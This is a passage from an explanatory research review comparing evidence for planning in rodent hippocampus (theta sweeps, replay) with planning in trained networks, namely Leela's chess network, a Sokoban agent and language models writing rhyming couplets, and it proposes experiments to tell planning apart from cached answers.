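where the sum runs over all legal moves m and π(m) is the probability the layer gives each move. Suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 20 points and has a probability of 0.7, while a sacrifice reduces it by 50 and has a probability of 0.3. The preference is then 14 − 15, or −1. If the layer instead gave the quiet move 0.9, it would be 18 − 5, or +13. In Leela, the early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king and making threats. Later layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

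To test whether this shift caused the errors, the researchers used positions from ordinary games to find the direction in the network's activations that would change each preference. They then pushed the activations in that direction while Leela solved puzzles. The most effective push, at layer 13, weakened the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the push.

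With the same push, Leela solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Pushes in random directions helped much less. The preference for safety therefore affects the outcome, but the recovery rate may overstate how often it displaced an answer that look-ahead had found. Most solutions in the forgotten set are attacking moves, so anything that makes Leela more aggressive should help. With the push, Leela also solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, even though these had no earlier solution to restore. Still, a tactical position usually offers several aggressive moves, and a general preference for attack wouldn't be enough to pick the right one.

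Another possible explanation is that the network was trained to prefer the safe move. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. In 77.5% of the puzzles, layer 13 was closer to the search's distribution of visits than the final output was.

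The positions probably never came up in training. Most sacrifices in ordinary games are bad, so a network that learned to avoid them would usually choose better moves. The last layer improves Leela's play overall by about 600 rating points. The preference for safety works like a cached answer. It is useful on average, but the network applies it even where its own look-ahead favors a sacrifice.

### Why the algorithm does not predict the move

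Look-ahead is only one of several influences on Leela's output. In the queen-sacrifice puzzle, the network had found the checkmate, but its last layer lowered the log odds of the sacrifice by about 0.9 and raised those of the pawn advance by about 1.8. The pawn advance finished ahead by a tenth of a percentage point. A prediction based only on the network having found the checkmate would therefore have been wrong, and someone who saw only the pawn advance might have concluded that Leela could not look two moves ahead.

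The experiments on solved puzzles could not reveal this problem because Jenner and colleagues kept only positions where Leela found the right move, so look-ahead and the final choice agreed in every puzzle. That selection was reasonable for testing whether look-ahead exists, since a future move is much easier to look for when researchers know what it should be.

When Leela plays as a full engine, the external search can recover the forgotten solutions given enough time, though this takes more search than it would with move probabilities from layer 13. On puzzles that Leela already solves, the final layer makes the search faster.

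Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks too, but they tested the causes in only one. They also haven't traced how that network produces its preference for safety. They can correct many of its wrong moves, but they can't yet calculate from the network's parts which influence will determine its move in a new position.

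## Rhymes chosen in advance in language models

Leela chooses a move in one forward pass, but a language model needs at least one pass for every word of a line of verse. If it has to follow a line ending in "grab it" with one that rhymes, it could produce the same couplet in two ways. It could improvise, choosing each word to fit what came before and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Or it could choose the last word first, say "rabbit", and write a line that leads there.

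Choosing the rhyme word first involves two separate abilities. In forward planning, the model represents the target word, or its sound, early in the line and later writes the target because of that representation. In backward planning, the model uses the representation to choose words that lead up to the target. A poet who picks "rabbit" in advance, writes whatever comes to mind and then adds "rabbit" at the end has planned forward but not backward.

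### Later words in earlier activations

Researchers first tested only whether they could read later words from a model's activations. In 2023, Pal and colleagues decoded tokens that a model had yet to write, using probes and a method that inserts activations into a different prompt and lets the model generate text from them. As Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Pal and colleagues didn't call this planning. They were right not to, because a model's later tokens can be predictable without any planning. For example, a probe could predict many tokens ahead when a model is counting in twos (0, 2, 4, 6 and so on).

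A language model's activations can contain information about later words for two reasons. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, call the first "pre-caching". Later passes can use the activations from earlier tokens, so training may teach a network to compute something only because it will help later. The second is "breadcrumbs", where the information most useful for predicting the next word also happens to help with later ones. In a recipe, for example, a representation of baking helps to predict the next word and also makes "oven" more likely ten words later.

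"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" compared ordinary models with "myopic" ones, in which each forward pass is trained to serve only the next token. On an artificial task, a network learned pre-caching, which means computing information that the next token doesn't need but later tokens will. On natural language, breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the next token that also help with later ones, explained more than pre-caching did, especially in smaller models. Pre-caching became more important as models grew. But ordinary prose seldom requires a writer to know a word well in advance. Rhyme is a better test because it fixes the sound of a line's last word before the line begins.

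### "Rabbit" at the line break

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes a couplet. The model's most likely continuation of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise the line, with rhyme and meaning together favouring "rabbit" only at the last word.

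A single unit in a network often responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built a replacement model, in which 30 million features approximate the network's feed-forward steps. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as a word or a sound. The researchers could follow the connections between active features to form a hypothesis about how the original model reached its output.

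For this couplet, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. These later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features in Haiku itself, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" taken from another poem, "green" became a likely ending. The same change at any other token had no effect.

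The "rabbit" features also affected the words before "rabbit". They promoted features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable three words earlier. When the target was "habit" instead, the comparison disappeared. So Haiku represented a word before writing it, and that representation affected its choice of earlier words, which meets this report's definition of planning. The choice of "rabbit" itself could still be a cached answer, since a model can easily learn to associate carrots and hunger with rabbits.

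In 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and 70% of the resulting lines ended in the injected word. After a line about moonlight, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when given "green" and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when given "rabbit". Neither ending rhymes with the first line, so Haiku was probably not reciting couplets it had memorised. But the 70% figure covers only the last word, and the rest of the line sometimes led up to it poorly. A poem about a bot called Claude continued with "who tried to be helpful and green", where "green" seems to have been tacked on.

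Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and they take this to mean that Haiku considers several possible endings. But they found no evidence that Haiku worked out a line for each ending and compared the results, as it would in a search.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, either the replacement model had no features for the planned words or Haiku didn't plan. Across all the tasks they studied, the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts, and they published the successes. The replacement model also copies Haiku's attention patterns without explaining them, and it leaves some of Haiku's activity unexplained. The interventions are more reliable evidence because the researchers could see directly what Haiku wrote. But Haiku is proprietary,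 so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment and have had to look for planning in other models.

### The same couplet, improvised

Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters, answered the same first line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tested whether it had chosen "habit" in advance. They counted a feature as planning if it met two conditions:

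- The feature points to a later token, in the sense that this token is among those it promotes most strongly.
- Suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the target, and removes the target from the output.

No feature met both criteria. The researchers then examined the roughly 26,000 features that contributed most to the choice of "habit". Some responded to sounds and others to expressions of compulsion, such as "had to grab". Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Gemma seems to have improvised the rhyme, so a successful rhyme isn't evidence of planning.

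Nainani and colleagues also examined 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, and found that it planned in some of them. In one task, it had to sort pairs by their second item, which Python indexes as 1. While the model was choosing a comma, a feature for the later "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and its program failed. The comma is useful only if more code follows, so the feature for the later "1" seems to have influenced the model's choice of a comma.

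In a less clear example, the model was writing a formula that would later need the digit 2. Suppressing a feature that promoted "2" made the model abandon the formula for a different method. The digit disappeared, but any change that made the model abandon the formula would have removed it, so the feature might represent this kind of formula rather than the digit itself. Gemma sometimes switched between planning and improvisation from one token to the next, so the question of whether it plans may have no single answer, even within one program.

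### An article before its noun

The choice between "a" and "an" is the smallest case of backward planning in English. A model asked what we call someone who handles financial records should write "an" only because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen tested five open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of jobs and objects. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time.

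Features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely where a model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where a model had been wrong. Boosting random features didn't help. The interventions became much weaker when the researchers blocked the effects that passed through other features, which suggests that these features don't simply promote "an" directly.

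A model could still treat "an accountant" as a single stored phrase, so the researchers also used arithmetic problems. If four of five dogs leave, the model should write that there "is" one. Small models could work out the number, but it did not affect the verb that came before it, and they wrote "there are 1 dog".

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested whether a change to the verb could explain a change to the number. They asked Gemma3 27B how many keys remained if there were seven and four were lost. They then steered its activations at the question mark towards those for questions with the answer 1. The model wrote "is" in 93% of samples and answered 1 in 58%. When they typed "is" into the prompt without steering, it never answered 1, so the steering must have changed the number other than through the verb. But this was one of the most successful prompts. Across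 all the test questions, steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama families. To steer a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", for example, they averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 lines for each sound. They subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result to a single token at the end of a new first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Steering was much less effective in only two models, both of which were small and already rhymed poorly.

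In one example, the first line of a couplet described a house of "sturdy, reddish brick". Gemma2 9B would normally continue "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards the sound of "pain", it was more likely to write "enduring sun and rain". The words before the rhyme also changed, but the new words might not have made "rain" any more likely.

To test this, the researchers removed the first line and the last word, then had the model complete the remaining text. Without the first line, only the remaining words could favour a particular rhyme. In every model, the intended rhyme returned more often than the chance rate, which they estimated from how often other rhymes appeared. It returned about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones. A shared topic can't easily explain this, because steered and unsteered lines followed the same first lines but favoured different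 sounds.

This is good evidence of some backward planning. The change in the final rhyme is weaker evidence of forward planning, because in most models steering worked best on the last word of the first line, in the early layers. Adding the sound of "pain" there may have much the same effect as replacing "brick" with "pain" in the prompt. A model that picked a rhyme for the first line only when it reached the end of the second would also produce the new sound.

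Preparation for the rhyme may also start late. The phrase "sun and" makes "rain" likely, but it begins only two words before the end of the line. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering's effect in four couplets. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affected word choice only near the end of the second line.

Most of these models seem to plan for a sound more than for a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer a line from "light" to "night" or the reverse, they changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Haiku, by contrast, had separate features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers suggest that planning for specific words may develop as models get larger.

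### Keeping the middle words and removing the steering

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. They had Qwen-3 32B write 985 new first lines on 43 topics, so the models could not have memorised the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting words that shared only a vowel.

The model appeared to write most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, features that signal an approaching line ending became active and made the model attend back to the last word of the first line. It then used that word's sound to produce a rhyme. The researchers suppressed these features on couplets that had rhymed before, and rhyming fell below 20% in every model but the smallest.

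The researchers then weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This steering also changed the middle words of their lines more than random sampling did. To test whether the new middle words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the model complete each line with and without steering.

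With the steering on, lines written for the new rhyme ended in it about as often as the original lines did, though they should have done so more often. With the steering off, the old rhyme returned nearly 60% of the time, whereas a well-prepared line should still tend to end in the new one.

Suppose that steering the brick couplet towards "rain" had produced "And stood for years against the rain". Without its last word, this line could end in "rain" or "trick". If the model was no longer steered and "brick" was still in its context, it might well write "trick", which would show that the earlier words allowed either ending. Now suppose that the steered line was "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain". "Sun and" strongly favours "rain", so the model would be more likely to keep "rain" and lose the rhyme with "brick". The high rate at which the old rhyme returned suggests that most steered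 lines were like the first example, where steering changed the ending but the earlier words did not commit the line to the new rhyme.

The middle words may still have contained some preparation for the new rhyme. The first line was still there, and it favoured the old rhyme, which could have outweighed a weak preference for the new one. The original lines returned to the old rhyme almost 100% of the time, about 40 points more often than the steered lines, so steering had weakened the lines' connection to the old rhyme. But Hanna and Ameisen note that the figure for the original lines is inflated, because they used only couplets that had already rhymed. The gap therefore can't be used to measure backward planning.

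This also explains much of the conflict with the result from the 23 models. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test could detect even a slight preference in the middle words. Hanna and Ameisen kept it, so the middle words had to compete with the original rhyme. Both experiments included Qwen-3 models, which passed the easier test but did not clearly pass the harder one. Their middle words probably favour the planned rhyme a little, but not enough to determine how the line ends.

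In a few couplets, Qwen-3 14B showed stronger preparation over a short distance, with a feature for "night" active before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted features of this kind in openings from children's stories. This changed one continuation from a girl who saw a cat "and started to follow it" to a girl who saw a cat "in the night". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the steered stories contained the intended word, adapted the words before it and remained coherent.

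### Where the model reads the rhyme from

A model might represent a future rhyme at the line break without using that representation. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) therefore distinguish two findings. A position has a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the later rhyme word from the activations there much better than from those at other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" if replacing its activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme makes the model use that rhyme.

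Probes trained on ordinary text predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyme word also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the break predicted it far better. The advantage of probes at the break over probes at the token after it grew with model size. In the Gemma-3 models, it rose from 11 percentage points at one billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

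The researchers then replaced the activations at each position, in all layers at once. They used five pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and sampled 20 completions for each pair. The table shows how often the model switched to the other line's rhyme.

| Model | Last word of first line replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
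| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

All four models rely on the last word of the first line, but only Gemma-3 27B also makes much use of the line break. In the other three, a probe would find the future rhyme at the line break, even though that position barely affects which rhyme the model produces. Ma and Rui suggest that the information could collect there simply because the line break attends to the rhyming word just before it.

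Around layer 30 of Gemma-3 27B, replacing the last word's activations stops having much effect on the rhyme, and replacing those at the line break starts to have one. Five attention heads move most of the information from the last word to the line break. When the researchers changed only what these heads carried between the two positions, the model switched rhymes 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced all the activations at the line break in the best single layer.

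The term "planning site" may be an overstatement. The heads copy information from the last word of the first line, but that information could be just the word's sound. The model needs the sound to rhyme, but it might not use it until the end of the next line. Ma and Rui measured which rhyme the model produced but not whether the words in between prepared for it. The features in Haiku are stronger evidence that a model represents a future word, because "rabbit" was not in the prompt.

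Hanna and Ameisen found the same gap in stories between the information a probe can read and the information a model uses. Following an earlier study that took successful probes as evidence of planning, they asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe at the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But when they replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that led to a different animal, the other prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time.

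Other tokens could have carried the information, so this doesn't prove that the model hadn't yet chosen the animal. But the sentences gave little sign of backward planning. One introduced "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many other animals.

### What size and training change

Planning tends to be stronger in larger models across the experiments, but the results differ on how large a model must be before it plans at all. Maar and colleagues found some planning in every model they tested, including those with one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that forward planning developed before backward planning, and that even their 14-billion-parameter model seldom planned several tokens ahead. Part of the difference comes from the tests, since one counts a small shift in probability as planning and the other does not.

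Model size doesn't determine where a model stores the rhyme. Maar and colleagues could steer rhymes at the line break in both Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, but the larger Llama-3.1 70B makes almost no use of that position. The difference may come from the architecture or training of the Gemma models, but nobody has identified the cause.

Instruction tuning also seems to improve planning. Instruction-tuned models scored higher on the rhyming measures than their base models. On the programming tasks, the base version of Gemma-2-2B did as well as the instruction-tuned version where the solution was improvised, but worse where it involved planning. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists in the base model.

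Hanna and Ameisen suggest that initial training does little to encourage planning. The model is then predicting each token of a text that someone else has written. If it wrongly favours "a" before "accountant", it still makes its next prediction from the original text, which has "an", so the mistake doesn't make that prediction harder. Reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, because a model trained on its own output has to continue from its mistakes. The rhyming experiments did not test this directly. They also used models from 2024 and 2025, so their results are a poor guide to how far ahead current systems plan.

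## Rats and networks compared, test by test

In the best-documented example of rhyming, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the last word of a line before it writes the first, but nobody has found the words in between represented alongside it. A rat's theta sweep does include the places on the way, and the cells fire in the order of those places. Both kinds of activity represent something still to come, but their structures differ so much that an experiment that works on one may be impossible on the other.

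### Where each system keeps the future

The hippocampus represents a path as a sequence of places over time. A theta sweep occurs within about an eighth of a second, and decoding a single instant of it would give only one place. The Sokoban agent represents its whole route at once, laid out over the squares of the board, so a researcher can decode the route from a single tick and see how the agent lengthens or replaces it in later ticks.

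Leela's chess network represents a future move in its activity at the square where the piece would land, mainly in the middle layers. Each layer runs only once, so information about the third move has to reach the first move's square by the final layer. A language model runs many passes, but each one adds a token to the text. By the time it gets to "rabbit", it has already written "His hunger was like a starving" and can't change those words, whereas a rat at a junction can still turn round.

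The Sokoban agent's closest counterpart in the brain may lie outside the hippocampus. Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *A new theory of planning* (2025) describes a theory developed by Kris Jensen and colleagues. Jensen also worked on the agent with rollouts. The theory builds on recordings in mice in which different groups of prefrontal neurons represented different steps of future behaviour at the same time. It proposes that neurons excite one another if they represent parts of the same future and inhibit one another if they represent incompatible futures. Given a starting point and a goal, the activity settles on a sequence that connects them. Jensen and colleagues call this a "spacetime attractor", and recurrent networks they trained on planning tasks learned the same solution.

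The Sokoban network has both kinds of connection. Its kernels extend a path from square to square, and its channels for different directions suppress each other. So far, the agreement is only between two sets of trained networks. The group predicts that prefrontal neurons are wired this way but has not yet tested it.

The hippocampus doesn't always trace a route either. In the Y-maze experiment by Coulter and colleagues, most of the rewarded events jumped to the end of the arm or represented only that end, which is more like holding a rhyme word than running through a path. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw argue in a 2026 review that grid cells make such jumps useful. According to NeuroBriefs' *Planning in the Brain* (2026), which summarises the review, they think grid-like codes let the brain skip across many states without simulating each step.

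### Reverse replay and the chess network's backward link

Leela's attention head L12H12, which in some puzzles links the third move's target square back to the first move's, could be seen as performing a kind of reverse replay. Both the head and reverse replay run against the order of events, and both could solve the problem of judging an early step whose value depends on what comes after it.

The backward direction is less informative in Leela than it seems, because the first move's score depends only on the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Any network of this design that looked ahead would need some way to carry information about later moves back to those squares. The hippocampus replays paths in both directions, so the direction of its replay needs explaining.

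The link also skips the opponent's reply, whereas reverse replay passes through the places in between. It has to if its purpose is to spread value back one step at a time. And a reverse replay often retraces a run that has just ended in a reward, while Leela's third move hasn't happened and may never happen. (Even this contrast is less sharp than it looks. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* points out that nobody knows whether the brain treats a replayed path as belonging to the past.)

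The largest difference between reverse replay and the head L12H12 is how long their effects last. If a rat learns from reverse replay, its stored values change, and it can use them the next day. L12H12 changes only the activations for the current position, and the network starts afresh on the next one. Also, no one has shown that the head carries a value rather than information about which square matters.

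The Sokoban network is a better match for reverse replay. Negative activity spreads back from a dead end step by step, carrying information about the outcome to the moves that led there, although it too leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers also tested the effect of this activity by reversing its sign at the wall, whereas none of the ripple experiments interrupted reverse replays without also interrupting forward ones.

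### Simulation as practice for later choices

*Artificial intelligence insights into hippocampal processing* (Wirtshafter and Wilson, 2022) compares the hippocampus with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess, Go and Atari games. MuZero has three learned functions. One turns the current board or screen into an internal state, a second predicts the next state and reward for a possible action, and a third estimates how good a state is and what to do there. A tree search chains the predictions together, passes the results back up the tree, then picks a move.

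Wirtshafter and Wilson match the first function with the maps formed by place and grid cells. They liken the second, which generates imagined states, to replay. They match the third with theta sequences and with place cells that predict future locations, as in the successor representation. From these comparisons, they predict, for example, that disrupting coordination between the hippocampus and areas that process action and reward should impair learning.

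These parallels are in function, and two systems can perform the same function by different means. Programmers wrote MuZero's tree search, so its presence is not evidence of what training or evolution would produce. The timing also matches poorly. MuZero searches before each move to choose it, but Wirtshafter and Wilson compare this search with replay during sleep and quiet rest, when a rat often has no choice to make.

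The mismatch is consistent with Mattar and Daw's review. As Omnicuris' *The Neuroscience of Planning* summarises it, simulation in the brain mostly supports learning, often long before any decision arises, and searching forward to make an immediate choice is a special case. Van der Meer and Bendor (2025) reach a similar view from the rodent evidence in *Awake replay*. They found only marginal support for the idea that awake replay guides decisions as they happen. They think it trains circuits outside the hippocampus and tags memories for strengthening during later sleep.

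Recordings from rats learning a new route support this view. *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning* reports that replays represented an efficient path before the rats began to use it, and that the rats needed these replays for the new behaviour to become stable. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* proposes that replay builds a map around a remembered goal, from which a rat can later read the way back. A rat using such a map at a junction would be looking up a route, even if replay had worked it out in advance.

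Replay may improve choices only as a side effect of making memories stronger and better organised. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* reproduces many replay findings with a model based on principles of memory, without assuming that replay exists to improve choices. Roscow and colleagues found that replay favouring surprising rewards best explained rats' choices. This fits better with replay as a form of learning from reward, but a memory system that favoured surprising events might behave similarly.

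If replay is mostly practice, its counterpart would be the search that produced Leela's training targets, rather than the activations of Leela's trained network, whose weights no longer change. That network would correspond to the circuits that replay trains. Replay could also serve both practice and the decision at hand. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* suggests that replay could change a decision through fast network activity while connections change more slowly in parallel.

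### Six tests applied to five systems

The marks in the table are based on the strongest available experiments. "Partly shown" means the result holds only in some cases or meets only part of the test. "Contradicted" means the experiment best able to detect the effect didn't find it, even if others did. The language-model row covers rhymes.

| System | Read out above proper controls | Present before the choice | Differs when the choice differs | Changing the content changes the action as predicted | Several options compared | Adapts to changed rewards or routes without new learning |
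|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta sweeps | Shown | Shown | Partly shown | Not tested | Partly shown | Not tested |
| Replay | Shown | Shown | Contradicted | Not tested | Partly shown | Not tested |
| Sokoban agent | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Partly shown |
| Chess network | Shown | Shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Not tested |
| Language model | Shown | Partly shown | Shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Not tested |

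The most debatable mark is "contradicted" for replay. Pfeiffer and Foster's replays matched the rat's next path, which is evidence in favour, but replays in the better-controlled eight-arm maze had almost no relation to the rat's choice. *The hippocampus as a generative model* discusses the same conflict and also concludes that replay may not be a signature of planning for the next move. If weeks of training had made replay unnecessary in the eight-arm maze, "partly shown" would be a better mark.

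Yu and colleagues found that theta sweeps pointed more strongly toward the goal before correct choices but were unrelated to the rat's next movement. The sweeps also pointed more consistently at the goal as a session went on, although the rats' choices didn't improve. If more consistent sweeps produced better choices, the choices might have improved too, unless the rats were already close to their best.

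Researchers have disrupted the theta rhythm, but nobody has changed the content of a sweep at a junction. Nakano and colleagues cite two experiments that disturbed the medial septum, a region that helps to generate theta. Disturbing it while rats ran up the centre arm towards a choice did not impair their performance. Disturbing it on the return arm did in one experiment, and disturbing it in the delay area did in the other, where it also reduced the rate of ripples. These results are evidence against the idea that rats need theta sweeps at the choice point, but they are not conclusive, because a rat that alternates between two arms could have stored its next turn before it entered the centre arm.

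In the fifth column, the marks for sweeps, replay and the language model reflect the same gap, which is that two options can be active together without being compared. Rats represent both arms, and Haiku represents both "rabbit" and "habit". Researchers have found the connections through which options compete only in the Sokoban network. In Leela, the effects of one line on the other were small.

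Leela also gets a lower mark than the Sokoban agent for changing the content. Patching the third move's target square made the winning first move less likely, as expected, but nobody has inserted a chosen third move and made Leela play the first move that prepares it. That would be equivalent to redirecting a box along a different route in Sokoban. Leela's mark in the previous column is due to the forgotten puzzles, where its future moves remained readable even though it played something else.

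Language models' results on these tests vary by model and poem. Gemma-2-2B did not plan its rhyme ahead, and Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of Haiku's poems. In many models, changing the target reliably changes the last word but has much less effect on the words leading up to it.

The last column is nearly empty. The Sokoban agent gets half a mark because it builds routes on boards it has never seen, and its kernels show how. It gets only half because the walls and targets are in plain view and nobody has changed what a target is worth. For rats, the closest experiment is the hunger and thirst one, where replay shifted away from what the rats wanted. Hunger and thirst alternated daily, so the rats could have learned a separate preference for each state. *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* reports that sleep replays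 came to favour the side with a new, larger reward, though no more of them ran towards the reward than before. The rats were updating their memories at the time, so this isn't adaptation without new learning.

### Borrowing interventions from networks

In the Sokoban experiments, researchers edited the network's planned route at a few squares and let the network fill in the rest. The equivalent test in a rat would be to push a hippocampal sequence towards one arm of the maze soon after it starts, then see whether the rest of the sequence and the rat itself go that way.

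Ripples are hard to detect in time to suppress them, but theta sweeps might be easier to target because they alternate between left and right. A researcher who has just decoded a sweep to the left could often predict that the next will go right and prepare to suppress it before it begins. If the entorhinal cells lead the hippocampus by about 35 milliseconds, as they did in one rat, they would give extra warning, and *RealtimeDecoder* may be fast enough to use it.

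Suppose the researcher suppresses only rightward sweeps as the rat approaches the junction. In control sessions, she suppresses the same number of sweeps regardless of direction. If the rat uses the sweeps to assess the arms, its errors should depend on which arm it can no longer represent. If it loses concentration when its theta rhythm is disturbed, its performance should suffer similarly in both kinds of session.

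Jenner and colleagues' experiment on L12H12 suggests another approach. They left the future move's own activations alone and cut the link that carried the information elsewhere. The equivalent in a rat would be to briefly block communication from the hippocampus to the prefrontal cortex whenever the hippocampus represents one particular arm, leaving the sequence itself intact. Stout and colleagues instead silenced the nucleus reuniens for longer, which blocks everything the two regions exchange along that route.

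All these tests look for an immediate effect. If replay trains other circuits, a researcher could change the right sequence just before a choice and see no effect on that choice. To detect the training, she would have to suppress replays of one path during a rest period and test the rat later, preferably when the rat had learned about a change just before the rest. Gridchyn and colleagues came close to this when they disrupted replay of a single environment.

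### Borrowing change tests from animal learning

Researchers can edit a network's activity almost at will, but they have seldom run the tests that psychologists use to distinguish planning from recalling cached answers. A network with frozen weights can't learn that a reward has changed unless the change appears in its input, and neither Leela nor the Sokoban agent has an input that would show this.

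One solution is to train the agent on Sokoban targets whose colours indicate their worth, keeping back some combinations of colour and layout for testing. For the route test, some squares could carry signs that send a box somewhere else, and researchers could swap two destinations after the agent began planning. They could then check whether the decoded route changed before the first push, and whether erasing the new route restored the old choice.

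A task designed for people shows how to change rewards from trial to trial. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, volunteers learned nine objects arranged in a one-way loop, each with a colour and a category, such as vehicle or animal. An offer named a starting object, a feature that earned points and a feature that ended the run. To value the offer, a volunteer had to go round the loop from the start to the stopping point, adding two points for each object with the rewarded feature and subtracting one for each object without it. The same object could therefore add points in one offer and subtract a point in the next.

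Researchers recorded the volunteers' brain activity with MEG and found signs that some of them simulated the loop step by step. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* reports that a trained recurrent agent reproduced the dynamics of this activity. Researchers could also alter one imagined object in the agent and check whether the value of the offer changes by the right number of points. With only nine objects and a few features, the agent could still learn a lookup table during long training, so the test would have to include some offers it had not seen in training.

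With a language model, a researcher can make the change in words. The researcher could give the model the first line about the carrot and then, just before the second line, forbid the word "rabbit". A model that planned should write a line that leads to "habit" from the start, while one that relied on a familiar continuation might still write "like a starving" and then have no good ending. The small maze could also be put in a prompt that describes which room leads where and then swaps the exits. The model would have to answer "left" or "right" immediately, without writing out its reasoning. Since the swap is in the prompt, a correct answer alone wouldn't be enough to show planning. The researcher would also have to find the intermediate room in the activations and show that replacing it reverses the answer.

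### Selection, unnatural activity and the choice of controls

Three of the studies selected which cases to analyse, which makes an effect easier to find but its frequency harder to judge. Jenner and colleagues kept about one chess puzzle in forty, so their results can't show how often Leela relies on look-ahead. Yu and colleagues examined rats' replay on the honeycomb maze only when the rat was at least 50 centimetres from the goal, which left 537 events from five rats. These replays ran towards the goal even when the rat had no direct path to it. In the MEG task, the researchers looked for step-by-step simulation in the volunteers whose choices already fitted a planning strategy.

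Interventions raise a different problem, because the activity they produce may never occur naturally. Even adding random vectors to the Sokoban agent's activations sometimes changed its route, so a vector with no intended meaning can still change a decision. Ripples induced by light are at least as artificial, and they affect cells that the experimenter isn't recording. In networks, it helps to patch in activations recorded on real inputs. Rats trained with neurofeedback produce the activity themselves, but only after days of being rewarded for it, and this training may change what the activity does.

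The experimenter also chooses the control, and this choice can determine the result, as it did with the two shuffles in the preplay example and with the couplets tested with and without their first lines.

Poor measurement can hide planning as well as create the appearance of it. *Replay and compositional computation* (2022) argues that recordings make replay look noisier than it is, because decoders are far from perfect and the brain is doing much besides the experimenter's task. Some replays that seemed unrelated to the rat's next choice in the eight-arm maze may have been misread or served another purpose. Researchers can read every activation in a network, so failing to find a plan there is somewhat stronger evidence that none exists, provided they looked for it in the form the network uses. Taufeeque and colleagues did so only on their second attempt.

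## What a represented future says about goals

Representing a future state, using that representation to choose, and pursuing the state as a goal are three different things. Researchers could find a plan in a rat or a network, and show that editing it changes the choice, without learning whether the system was pursuing the outcome as a goal.

A system can represent a future state without using the representation. In Qwen3 32B, a probe can predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, but replacing those activations almost never changes the rhyme. A system can also use a represented state without pursuing it. A rat that was once shocked at the end of a maze arm might use its representation of that arm to avoid it.

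Even a rat that heads for the place it represents may not have that place as its goal. The representation of a food box could keep triggering a left turn after the rat has lost all interest in the food. Psychologists who study animal learning have tests that can detect this.

### Two tests from animal learning

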